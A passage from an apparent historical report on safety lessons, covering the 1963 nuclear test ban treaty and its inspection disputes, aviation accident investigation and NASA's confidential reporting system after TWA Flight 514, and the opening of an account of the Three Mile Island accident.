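Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. They showed that strontium-90 had risen in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s. Later results showed about 50 times as much in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950. Only the smaller, earlier rise could have influenced the debate over the treaty, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969, though popular accounts often connect the later figure with the treaty.

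The survey measured exposure, not disease. To get from one to the other, scientists had to estimate the effects of very small doses. The chemist Linus Pauling argued that even a tiny risk matters when it applies to everyone. If fallout gave each of the world's 3 billion people an additional 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, for example, it would kill

3,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 30,000 people

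and no doctor could tell which 30,000. Defenders of testing replied that such small doses might do no harm at all, and scientists still debate the point. Burr and Montford cite a tentative American government study from 2001, which estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. More than 9,000 scientists from dozens of countries had signed it. The petition made it harder for the AEC to present concern about fallout as ignorance, though it could not settle the scientific question.

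### The moratorium and the quarrel over inspections

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. In May 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower, worried about the damage to his country's reputation, told his advisers, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." But the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon opposed a halt. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put pressure on Washington. All three countries carried out a final series of tests that autumn and then stopped.

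This moratorium lasted almost three years, although France, which was not part of it, tested its first bomb in 1960. The moratorium was voluntary, with no treaty and no agreed means of checking compliance. Khrushchev ended it on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The two superpowers then exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

Meanwhile their negotiators, together with the British, had been trying to agree on a permanent ban on all tests. The main obstacle was underground testing. Seismographs can detect an underground explosion from far away, but in the 1950s it was often difficult to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Experts from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as 1 kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests as small as 5 kilotons. The American government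 then announced new data suggesting that many more earthquakes would look like tests. The Soviets rightly challenged the figures. The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of unidentified tremors to check whether they were nuclear tests. For a time it asked for 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, enough to examine a fifth of these tremors. The Soviets usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961 and offered two or three again at the end of 1962. By then Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five or six.

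The difference mattered. Twenty inspections for a fifth of the tremors implies about 100 tremors a year. Suppose that a government hid five tests among them and that inspectors chose their sites at random. The chance of examining at least one of the tests would be about

1 − (1 − 0.20)^5 = 67%

with 20 inspections, but only

1 − (1 − 0.03)^5 = 14%

with three. Inspectors would not really choose at random, because intelligence reports could direct them to the most suspicious places. Some American officials also argued that even an imperfect system would deter cheating, since a government could not be sure of escaping detection.

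The quarrel was also political, and no number of inspections would have satisfied everyone involved. Khrushchev called inspections a cover for spying, and Eisenhower did value them partly as a way to get qualified observers into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. In the United States, the military and the weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, and conservative senators demanded a system that nobody could cheat.

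### A ban without inspectors

The solution was to ban only the tests that other countries could detect from outside. An explosion in the air produces a flash, a radio pulse and pressure waves that travel long distances. Its radioactive fallout, which endangers other countries, also helps them detect the test, because it drifts across borders and aircraft can collect it on filters. Sound from an underwater explosion also travels far. The US Air Force already ran a worldwide detection network, and after the treaty the United States offered the British equipment for stations in places such as Fiji and Mauritius, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

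This solution was several years old. John McCone, the chairman of the AEC, proposed banning only atmospheric tests in January 1959, and Eisenhower offered the Soviets a version of it that April. They refused, and did so again when the Americans returned to the idea in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until the late spring of 1963, changing his position after secret correspondence with Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and a June speech in which Kennedy called for better relations. Negotiators agreed on a text in Moscow by late July.

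The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris leaves the testing country's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The treaty does not provide for inspections.

Kennedy still needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. They accepted it on conditions that included continued nuclear testing, now only underground, and better monitoring of other countries. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on September 24, 1963, and it came into force on October 10. That day, the Norwegian Nobel Committee announced that Pauling had won the Peace Prize for 1962.

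### Why the treaty happened

The simplest explanation for the 1963 test ban treaty is public fear of fallout. The National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* stresses this concern, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) quotes the signatories' stated wish to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives the protest movement much of the credit for pushing governments toward a ban. The treaty's terms fit this explanation well, since they banned the tests that spread fallout and allowed most others.

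Fear of fallout explains the timing of the treaty less well, because that fear had been strong since 1954 and the American government had been willing to sign a limited ban since 1959. Any explanation therefore has to account for Khrushchev's change of mind in 1963. He cared about opinion abroad, but it is unclear why that would have moved him then and not earlier.

The missile crisis may be part of the answer. On October 28, 1962, the day it ended, Khrushchev proposed more talks on disarmament, and Kennedy replied that they should give priority to the spread of nuclear weapons and to a test ban. The State Department's *Editorial Note* prints both passages. Burr and Montford say that the crisis increased interest in a ban on both sides. But it did not end the dispute over inspections, and Khrushchev continued to reject a limited ban for more than six months, so if fear of war was decisive,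 its effect was slow.

Strategic interests also mattered. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and China especially concerned him. The National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge* shows that American officials had linked test bans to the spread of nuclear weapons since the 1950s. The Soviets feared a West German bomb. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) treats the test ban as part of a wider settlement over Germany, in which keeping West Germany non-nuclear was central. By the summer of 1963, the Soviet Union was also quarreling openly with China. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator in Moscow, thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate the Chinese.

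The quarrel with China helps to explain the treaty's timing, but the treaty was poorly suited to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons because a new nuclear power could test underground. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that the treaty would prevent this, though they thought it worth trying. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1964 that neither cost nor geology would stop a country from testing its first weapon underground.

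Fallout most likely determined what the treaty banned, while the crisis and the quarrel with China made Khrushchev willing to accept a ban he had refused for years. Historians cannot easily separate the effects of the crisis and the quarrel, because both influenced him during the same months. A limited ban might well have come without the crisis, though perhaps not in 1963.

The treaty may also have made later agreements easier. The Option Space, a newsletter that looks for lessons about AI in historical warning shots, argues that the hotline and the treaty became "scaffolding" for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first agreement to limit strategic arms in 1972. The sequence makes this plausible but does not prove it, since governments had been discussing how to stop the spread of nuclear weapons before the crisis. The newsletter also describes both agreements of 1963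 as bilateral, but the test ban had three original parties and more than 100 countries joined it.

### What the treaty changed

The clearest record of the treaty's results is in the air. Neutrons from nuclear explosions turn some atmospheric nitrogen into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that also occurs naturally. By the time of the treaty, tests had nearly doubled its concentration in the Northern Hemisphere. The concentration then began a long decline.

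Radioactive decay explains almost none of the decline in carbon-14. Its half-life is 5,730 years, so less than 1% decays in 60 years. The oceans and plants absorbed the excess, and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels diluted what remained. These processes had begun before 1963, but new explosions had been adding carbon-14 faster than they could offset it. The decline therefore shows that the large additions stopped. Strontium-90 provides more direct evidence about the harm. Its level in milk also began to fall within a year or two, as debris from the tests of 1961 and 1962 settled out of the upper atmosphere.

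The treaty was not solely responsible for ending the superpowers' atmospheric tests, because both had finished their last series by the end of 1962. They might have refrained from further tests without it, but their previous voluntary pause had collapsed after three years. Burr and Montford count 50 atmospheric tests by France in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, and 23 by China from 1964 to 1980. Neither country had signed the treaty, which suggests that nuclear powers would not have given up atmospheric testing voluntarily. The comparison is imperfect because France and China were still developing their first weapons, while the superpowers already had large arsenals.

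The three original parties largely complied, but some underground tests leaked. A Soviet test in January 1965 released debris that American aircraft collected outside Soviet territory. The worst American leak, from a test called Baneberry in December 1970, sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air, and Canada detected particles from it. The United States suspended testing for six months and improved its containment methods, but Soviet leaks continued. The two governments complained to each other in private and generally avoided publicity, which protected the treaty but also shielded their testing programs from criticism.

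Those programs grew. By official counts, the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, and about two-thirds of each country's tests came after the treaty. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success but conclude that it also helped the arms race by making underground tests routine. With less fallout to worry about, the public had less reason to object to testing, and the superpowers did not return seriously to a complete ban until the late 1970s. Governments did not agree on one until 1996, and it has never come into force.

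France moved its tests underground after 1974, following protests and a lawsuit by Australia and New Zealand at the International Court of Justice. China held its last atmospheric test in October 1980, and no country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since.

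## Aviation: accident investigation and confidential reporting

Governments wrote the 1914 convention on ships and the 1963 agreements in response to particular dangers. In commercial aviation, they also built permanent institutions for learning from accidents. Investigators examine serious crashes and publish their findings, and since 1976 American pilots, controllers and other aviation workers have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence.

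### The Grand Canyon collision

On the morning of June 30, 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart. About an hour and a half later they collided at 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The TWA captain had asked to climb to 21,000 feet, but controllers refused because the United flight was at that altitude. They then approved his request to fly at least 1,000 feet above the clouds, which took him to 21,000 feet anyway. Both planes had left the controlled airways, where controllers kept flights apart. Elsewhere, pilots had to see and avoid each other, and controllers had no duty to warn them.

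The Grand Canyon collision probably hastened a reform that was already under way. In February 1956 President Eisenhower had appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to plan the modernization of the airways, and in 1957 Curtis recommended a single independent agency for aviation. Congress acted only after two more collisions, both between airliners and military jets, killed 61 people in April and May 1958. The Federal Aviation Act, which Eisenhower signed that August, created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The new agency managed the airspace for civil and military planes and wrote the safety rules.

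The new agency did not end collisions. In December 1960 a United jet and a TWA airliner collided over New York City, killing 134 people, six of them on the ground. Neither plane in the Grand Canyon collision had carried a flight recorder, so investigators had to work out the angle of the collision from marks on the wreckage. The United jet in 1960 did carry one, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated air accidents, used its data to confirm that the United crew had flown about 11 miles past the point where their clearance ended.

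### Separating the investigators from the regulator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over accident investigation in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, which also included the FAA. This made investigators dependent on a department they might need to criticize, because they often have to ask whether the FAA's rules or controllers contributed to a crash. The Independent Safety Board Act, which President Gerald Ford signed in January 1975, took the Board out of the department that April. At the time, the Board was investigating a crash in which the FAA's conduct was a central issue.

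### TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was flying from Indianapolis to Washington National Airport via Columbus. High crosswinds had stopped landings at National, so the captain diverted to Dulles, west of the city. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) reconstructs what followed.

The crew expected to land on runway 12, which had no instrument system to guide planes down a steady slope. Pilots approaching it flew toward a radio beacon and descended in steps, going lower only after passing certain points on the chart. At 11:04 a.m. the flight was level at 7,000 feet, 44 nautical miles from the airport, when the controller cleared it for the approach without mentioning a minimum altitude. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 727-231*, the captain said, "Eighteen hundred is the bottom."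 The first officer immediately began to descend to 1,800 feet.

That altitude was safe only much closer to the airport. The approach chart's plan view, a map from above, gave a minimum of 3,400 feet as far as Round Hill, a navigational point about 18 nautical miles out. Its profile view, drawn from the side, covered only the last 6 nautical miles and gave a minimum of 1,800 feet. On the way down the captain noticed the 3,400-foot minimum and discussed it with his crew, but he decided that it did not apply to them. At about 11:10 the plane hit the western slope of Mount Weather, 25 nautical miles from Dulles, at an elevation of about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people aboard. At 3,400 feet it would have cleared the point of impact by some 1,700 feet.

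Common practice helps explain the captain's mistake. Controllers guiding planes by radar often sent them below the altitudes on the charts, using separate safe altitudes that pilots could not look up. Pilots testified that they had become used to this help and often did not know their exact position relative to the terrain. The captain apparently believed that if a controller with radar cleared him for the approach without giving a minimum altitude, he could safely descend all the way, but the controller expected him to follow the altitudes on the chart.

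The FAA's documents did not settle who was right. The controllers' handbook required altitude restrictions for a "radar arrival" where terrain was a problem, but it did not define the term, and FAA witnesses insisted that Flight 514 was not one. In early 1970, an FAA manual advised pilots to begin descending to the approach altitude as soon as possible after receiving a clearance. The FAA deleted that sentence in May without marking the change, and some pilots never noticed.

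About half an hour before the crash, another airline captain received a similar clearance at Dulles. He asked the controller for the minimum altitude, accepted an offer of radar guidance and landed safely.

### How the investigation worked

The FAA notified the Board of the crash at 11:25 a.m., and the Board sent a team to the mountain. The team split into working groups on subjects such as air traffic control, weather, engines and the flight recorders.

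One of the plane's two recorders had traced altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration on metal foil, and the other had taped the voices in the cockpit. Investigators combined the data to plot the plane's path and checked the recorded altitudes against instruments from the wreckage. They found no mechanical failure and no serious fault in the altimeters. They needed the voice recording to explain why the crew descended so early, because the altitude trace alone could not show the reason.

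Much of the expertise came from organizations with a stake in the result, including TWA, the FAA, Boeing, the engine manufacturer, and the pilots' and controllers' unions. The Board lets such organizations, called *parties*, help collect the facts, but it writes the analysis itself. This gives the Board access to people who know the equipment and procedures, but each party also has a reason to direct attention away from itself. Including opposing parties offers some protection, since the pilots' union and the FAA can challenge each other's version of events. The parties heard witnesses questioned at a public hearing that opened in January 1975.

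The Board's members then vote on a *probable cause*. For Flight 514, three of the five members chose the crew's decision to descend, which they attributed to unclear air traffic control procedures. They listed the FAA's failure to resolve a confusion it had known about for several years as a contributing factor. The two dissenters, Francis McAdams and William Haley, thought there had been no real confusion over terms. In their view, Flight 514 was plainly a radar arrival, the controller had failed to apply his own handbook, and the pilot should have kept to the chart or asked. All five members had the same recordings and testimony, so the probable cause was partly a matter of judgment.

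Finally, the Board makes recommendations, and after this crash it sent the FAA 14 of them. In one, included in the FAA's *NTSB Recommendations Relative to TWA Flight 514, December 1, 1974*, the Board asked the agency to require controllers to issue safety advisories to pilots, which the handbook had left to their discretion. The Board cannot compel anyone to adopt its recommendations. The Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days but can refuse, so the Board depends on publicity and the quality of its evidence.

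By the time the Board published its report in November 1975, the FAA had changed its procedures so that controllers would give altitude restrictions, and had revised the rules on what pilots should do after a clearance. It had also ordered airlines to install ground-proximity warning systems by December 1975, and was adding an altitude alarm to controllers' radar.

Other countries follow a similar procedure under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Under the annex, which the United Nations' aviation agency first adopted in 1951, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. This rule is meant to encourage witnesses to speak openly. It does not stop police or courts from holding their own inquiries, although American law keeps the Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. The country where a crash happens leads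 the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the plane may send representatives.

People still read a finding of cause as a finding of fault. In its account of Flight 514, the FAA says that primary responsibility fell on the pilots, but the Board divided the cause between the crew's decision and the FAA's procedures.

### The warnings before the crash

The investigators found that several people had recognized the danger before the crash. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967. In July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the agency that the confusion over approach clearances was potentially disastrous, and the FAA replied that it was studying the problem. That December the FAA sent controllers a notice about the misunderstanding, but canceled it the following June. It was still corresponding with the Air Force about the matter ten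 days after the crash.

An even closer warning came in October 1974, when an airline crew approaching the same runway at Dulles received the same kind of clearance, made the same mistake and descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles from the beacon. They missed the mountain, landed without incident and realized what they had done when they looked at the chart again. The Board's report does not name the airline, but *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Connell, 2017), a briefing by the system's director, identifies it as United.

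The crew reported their mistake because United had started an internal safety program that January. Its pilots could report without giving their names, and the company promised not to punish them or give outside agencies any information that would identify the people involved. United then warned its own pilots that the words "cleared for approach" generally put them on their own, but it did not warn other airlines or make a recommendation to the FAA.

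United had contacted the FAA's staff at the Dulles tower about the incident, although many retellings say that the report never left the airline. United's representative believed afterwards that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 nautical miles out and would usually monitor the flights by radar. Flight 514 received its clearance 44 nautical miles out. Somebody at the FAA knew about the problem, but neither the airline nor the tower had a routine way to alert everyone else who flew or supervised that approach. United also asked several of its pilots to interpret the chart, and all of them did so correctly, which probably made the incident look like one crew's error.

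### Why NASA receives the reports

Witnesses at the hearing said that pilots and controllers did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and asked for a system that gave them immunity. The FAA set up its own Aviation Safety Reporting Program in the spring of 1975, before the Board finished its report.

The FAA could suspend pilots' licenses, and it also employed the controllers. A pilot who admitted flying at the wrong altitude would be confessing to the agency that enforced the rule. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, an association of private pilots, explains that the FAA recognized its powers would discourage people from trusting the program. The FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA had researchers who studied human error in the cockpit, and it could not punish anyone.

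The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. An industry-wide advisory committee helped design it, and *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* credits committee members with winning over their own unions. The ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, a summary of that period. NASA sent 130 alert bulletins about possible hazards and received responses to 108.

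### How ASRS works

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, including flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. The FAA pays for the system and NASA runs it. An analyst reads each report and removes anything that could identify the reporter. NASA sends the reporter a dated slip as proof of filing and keeps no copy of the name. The anonymous report may then go into a public database.

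When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA alerts the organization responsible. NASA does not verify the report first and cannot order a repair. It also publishes excerpts in a monthly newsletter so that pilots can learn from others' mistakes. No such channel existed for the United crew's account in 1974.

The protection for reporters has two parts. First, the FAA may not use a report to NASA as evidence in a disciplinary case, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with the names still attached. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend the license, provided that:

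- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the person has had no other violation in the previous five years;
- the person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

These terms give people a strong reason to report quickly, but they do not excuse recklessness. Some pilots therefore file mainly to protect themselves, which hardly matters for learning about hazards as long as their accounts are accurate.

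NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives the total as more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts. The system usually receives over 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of these, private and other general aviation pilots 16%, flight attendants 15% and controllers 3%. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports, compared with one for every 11 in the first quarter of 1976, most likely because people now report many more minor or familiar problems. Railroads, hospitals and fire departments have adopted similar systems, and some proposals for reporting AI incidents are partly based on it.

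Warnings can prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. American regulators had signs of danger before the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2019 and the midair collision near Washington in 2025.

### What voluntary reports cannot measure

The number of reports depends both on how often something goes wrong and on how willing people are to say so. If N is the number of incidents and r is the share that people report, then

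reports = N × r

and NASA can count only the reports. Suppose that 1,000 crews a year descend too early and 10% of them report it, which gives 100 reports. If a reform halves the number of mistakes and also raises the share reported to 30%, there will be 150 reports. The danger has fallen by half, but the count has gone up by half.

The number of reports can be a misleading measure of risk. ASRS received about 32,000 reports a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and an average of 11,000 a month in 2025, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). Reports therefore increased about fourfold while the risk of dying on a flight fell steeply.

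A decline in reports is just as ambiguous. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a similar program for charter and business flights, saw a fall in reports involving regulatory violations in 2025. AIN relayed the foundation's caution that fewer employees might simply be taking part. A review by ACSF (2026) concluded that its data were useful for locating risk but not yet good enough to measure how much the risk had changed.

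Reports can show that a particular hazard exists, and sometimes why. To find out whether flying has become safer, analysts have to count deaths.

### The long-run record

Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor who studies aviation safety, measures the risk of flying as passenger deaths per boarding, because passengers want to know how likely they are to die on their next flight. In a 2024 paper, he and Jan Reig Torra extended the worldwide figures to 2022. The table uses the numbers in MIT News' *Study*, the university's account of the paper, and the last column is calculated from them.

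| Period | One death per | Improvement on previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk fell about 39-fold. Barnett puts the decline at about 7% a year, which is enough to halve the risk every decade:

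(1 − 0.07)^10 = 0.48

The risk varies widely around this average from country to country. In 2018–2022 it was about 1 in 80 million in the two safer groups of countries, which include the United States, the European Union, China, India and Brazil. In the remaining countries it was 36.5 times as high as in the safest group. The 1 in 80 million figure depends heavily on a few events. Of the 153 passengers who died in the two safer groups, 123 were on a single China Eastern flight. Without that crash the rate would have been about 1 in 400 million.

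The figures since 2022 vary from year to year and do not show that the trend has ended. Cirium, an aviation data company, counts 238 passenger deaths in 2024, most of them in the crash of a Jeju Air jet that December, and describes the total as high compared with 2023. *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* (Learmount, 2026) reports 420 deaths in 11 fatal accidents in 2025, compared with an average of 276 deaths a year over the most recent decade. More than half of the 420 died in the Air India crash at Ahmedabad in June. With about 5 billion boardings a year, the risk would be roughly 1 in 20 million for 2024, which is lower than in 2018–2022, and 1 in 12 million for 2025, which is slightly higher. These comparisons are approximate because the counts do not use identical definitions.

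### How much credit investigation and reporting deserve

The decline did not obviously speed up after the reforms of 1975 and 1976. This is weak evidence against the reforms, because they were American while the data cover the whole world and include less than a decade from before ASRS. But a steady decline is very hard to attribute to any single measure. Barnett and Reig Torra concentrated on measuring the trend, and Barnett only suggests causes, including collision avoidance systems, training and the work of the FAA and the NTSB.

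Better machines probably account for a large part of the improvement. Jet engines fail much less often than the piston engines they replaced, and *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote when he was director of ASRS, says that improved aircraft and ground equipment left human error as the conspicuous remaining problem. An undated opinion article from FlightGlobal attributes most of the gains to technology, and a final burst in the 1990s to managers who began to use data to find risks before accidents happened. It also says improvement stopped after 2003. Barnett's figures contradict this, since they show the largest gain between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017.

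The clearest evidence for a single device concerns the ground-proximity warning system, which the engineer Donald Bateman developed to prevent crashes in which a crew flies a working plane into the ground, as happened on Flight 514. It uses a radio altimeter to detect that the ground is approaching too fast and warns the pilots to pull up. Flight 514 had only a simple altimeter alarm, which first sounded seven seconds before impact. The FAA says the warning system and its successor helped reduce such crashes from one in every 3 million flights to less than one in 20 million. This reduction, at least sixfold, is more persuasive than a fall in accidents generally because it is in the kind of accident the device was meant to prevent. However, clearer charts, altitude restrictions and radar alarms were introduced during the same years for the same purpose.

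The early system also could give little warning of a steep mountain ahead, because it measured the ground directly below the plane. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet with a working system hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and only four of the 163 people aboard survived. The FAA then moved to require a version that compares the plane's position with a map of the terrain.

Technology and investigation both deserve credit for these safety improvements. Bateman had developed his device before Flight 514 crashed, but most airliners did not carry it until the FAA required it. The Cali investigation exposed the weakness of the first version. In both cases, engineers supplied the remedy and a crash investigation helped show why airlines needed it. Investigation and reporting save lives only when they lead someone to change equipment, procedures or training, so they contribute mainly by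 making these changes come sooner or fit the problem better.

The evidence for reporting on its own is weaker. NASA says that ASRS was important to crew resource management, a form of training that teaches junior pilots to question their captain and captains to listen. It also credits ASRS with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during takeoff and landing, and with an early role in collision avoidance systems. NASA made these claims while celebrating its own program, and each change also had other causes. The sterile cockpit rule also followed the NTSB's investigation of a 1974 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, where the pilots had been chatting during the approach. Congress required collision avoidance systems on airliners only after a midair collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986.

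ASRS has clearly passed the tests of adoption, use and durability. It has run continuously for fifty years and receives more reports than ever. It has probably prevented accidents, because it passes on the kind of warning that was not shared beyond United and the Dulles tower in 1974. But NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

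## Three Mile Island and the reform of American nuclear power

From 1976, pilots who made a mistake could report it in confidence, and NASA would warn others. The nuclear industry had no comparable way to share its experience in 1979. Plants reported incidents to the NRC, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the agency had no systematic method of searching the reports for signs of a wider problem. Congress's auditors had criticized the NRC for this in 1978, and the agency had not corrected it by the time of the accident on March 28, 1979.

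### The accident

The accident happened in the newer of two reactors on an island in the Susquehanna River, 10 miles southeast of Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor's core consisted of uranium fuel in long metal tubes. Splitting uranium atoms heated the water around the tubes, and pumps moved this water through a closed *primary loop* under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. In two steam generators, the hot water heated a separate loop of *feedwater*, which turned to steam and drove a turbine.

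Water had to cover the core even after a shutdown, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. But the reactor had no gauge for its water level. The operators inferred it from the level in the *pressurizer*, a tank attached to the primary loop. The tank normally held about half water and half steam, with the steam serving as a cushion for controlling the pressure. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high.

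*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, begins its detailed account just after 4:00 a.m., when the feedwater pumps stopped. Workers had been clearing a clogged pipe in the system that purified the feedwater, and water had probably leaked into the air lines that controlled the system's valves. The same leak had occurred at least twice before. The steam generators could no longer remove enough heat, so the water in the primary loop grew hotter and expanded. The pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction.

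Backup feedwater pumps started, but closed valves on both pipes kept the water from reaching the steam generators. A maintenance tag hid one of the two warning lights. An operator opened the valves eight minutes later. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, though it distracted the crew.

The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The indicator light showed only that the signal to close had been sent, so the operators believed the valve had shut. In the first 100 minutes, the primary loop lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity, through this valve and a drain line the operators were using.

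About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began to add roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute. That would have protected the core even with the valve stuck open. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators thought the loop was nearly full. They had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would lose the steam cushion. Within a few minutes they shut off one emergency pump and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

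At first the water level in the pressurizer rose because the water was expanding and the pumps were adding more. After five and a half minutes, the pressure had fallen so far that water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam bubbles pushed more water up into the pressurizer. The gauge therefore kept reading high while the reactor was running short of water.

The operators had other clues. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and their procedures required them to close a backup valve, known as the block valve, at 130°F. But the pipe had been hotter than that for weeks because of a leak, so they dismissed the reading. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour and a half behind.

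Shortly after 5:00 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake, because they were now pumping steam as well as water. The operators turned them off to prevent damage, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core. More water boiled away, exposing the top of the core. The metal tubes overheated and reacted with the steam, producing hydrogen. At 6:22 the crew finally closed the block valve, though witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was. The operators did not restore the emergency flow for almost another hour.

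### How much harm it did

The reactor stood inside a concrete containment building with walls four feet thick. Hydrogen burned or exploded inside the building that afternoon, but the building held and contained almost all of the most dangerous material. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem. A chest X-ray gives about 6, and natural background radiation in the area gives 100 to 125 a year. The highest dose at the edge of the site would have been less than 100 millirem.

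The President's Commission used a projection of 0.7 cancer deaths among those 2 million people to illustrate the risk. When an average number of rare events is λ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k events:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

In a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.7 deaths, the chance of no deaths is about 50%, of one death 35% and of two deaths 12%. Nobody could detect such a small effect, since 325,000 of the same people, give or take 1,000, would die of cancer anyway.

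The commission concluded that the main health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress, and mistakes by officials made it worse. On March 30, two days after the accident began, NRC officials misinterpreted a burst of radiation and recommended evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. That weekend, other NRC officials wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor was about to explode.

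The damage to the reactor was much worse than investigators first believed. In October 1979 the commission reported that between none and a few tons of the fuel might have melted by one process. Workers could not examine the core until years later. According to the NRC's *Three Mile Island Accident of 1979 Knowledge Management Digest* (2012), about 19 metric tons of debris had moved to the bottom of the steel reactor vessel, which held. The accident therefore came closer to a large release of radiation than the doses suggest, though it also showed that the vessel could survive more than engineers had assumed.

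### Warnings before the accident

When a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, wrote that the same sequence at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. He urged the company to give operators clear instructions. The President's Commission found that his warning, written 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, "fell between the cracks".

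At least three other people had noticed the danger:

- An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake.
- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, analyzed how a rising pressurizer level could mislead operators. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978, took nine months to reply and told none of its customers about his concern.
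- An NRC inspector spent five months trying to interest his superiors in what had happened at Davis-Besse. He then went directly to two of the agency's five commissioners, who took him seriously. They met one week before the accident.

The NRC published an account of Davis-Besse under the heading "valve malfunction", but it left out the operators' important mistake, which was interrupting the emergency cooling. Even a better account might not have reached the operators at Three Mile Island, whose training department held one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants.

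Hindsight does not explain why four people separately identified the same error before the accident, and the nine earlier valve failures at Babcock & Wilcox plants gave the company a reason to take their warnings seriously. Still, the commission did not count the warnings that turned out to be unimportant, and investigators who know how an accident happened can usually find someone who predicted it.

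### The commission's findings

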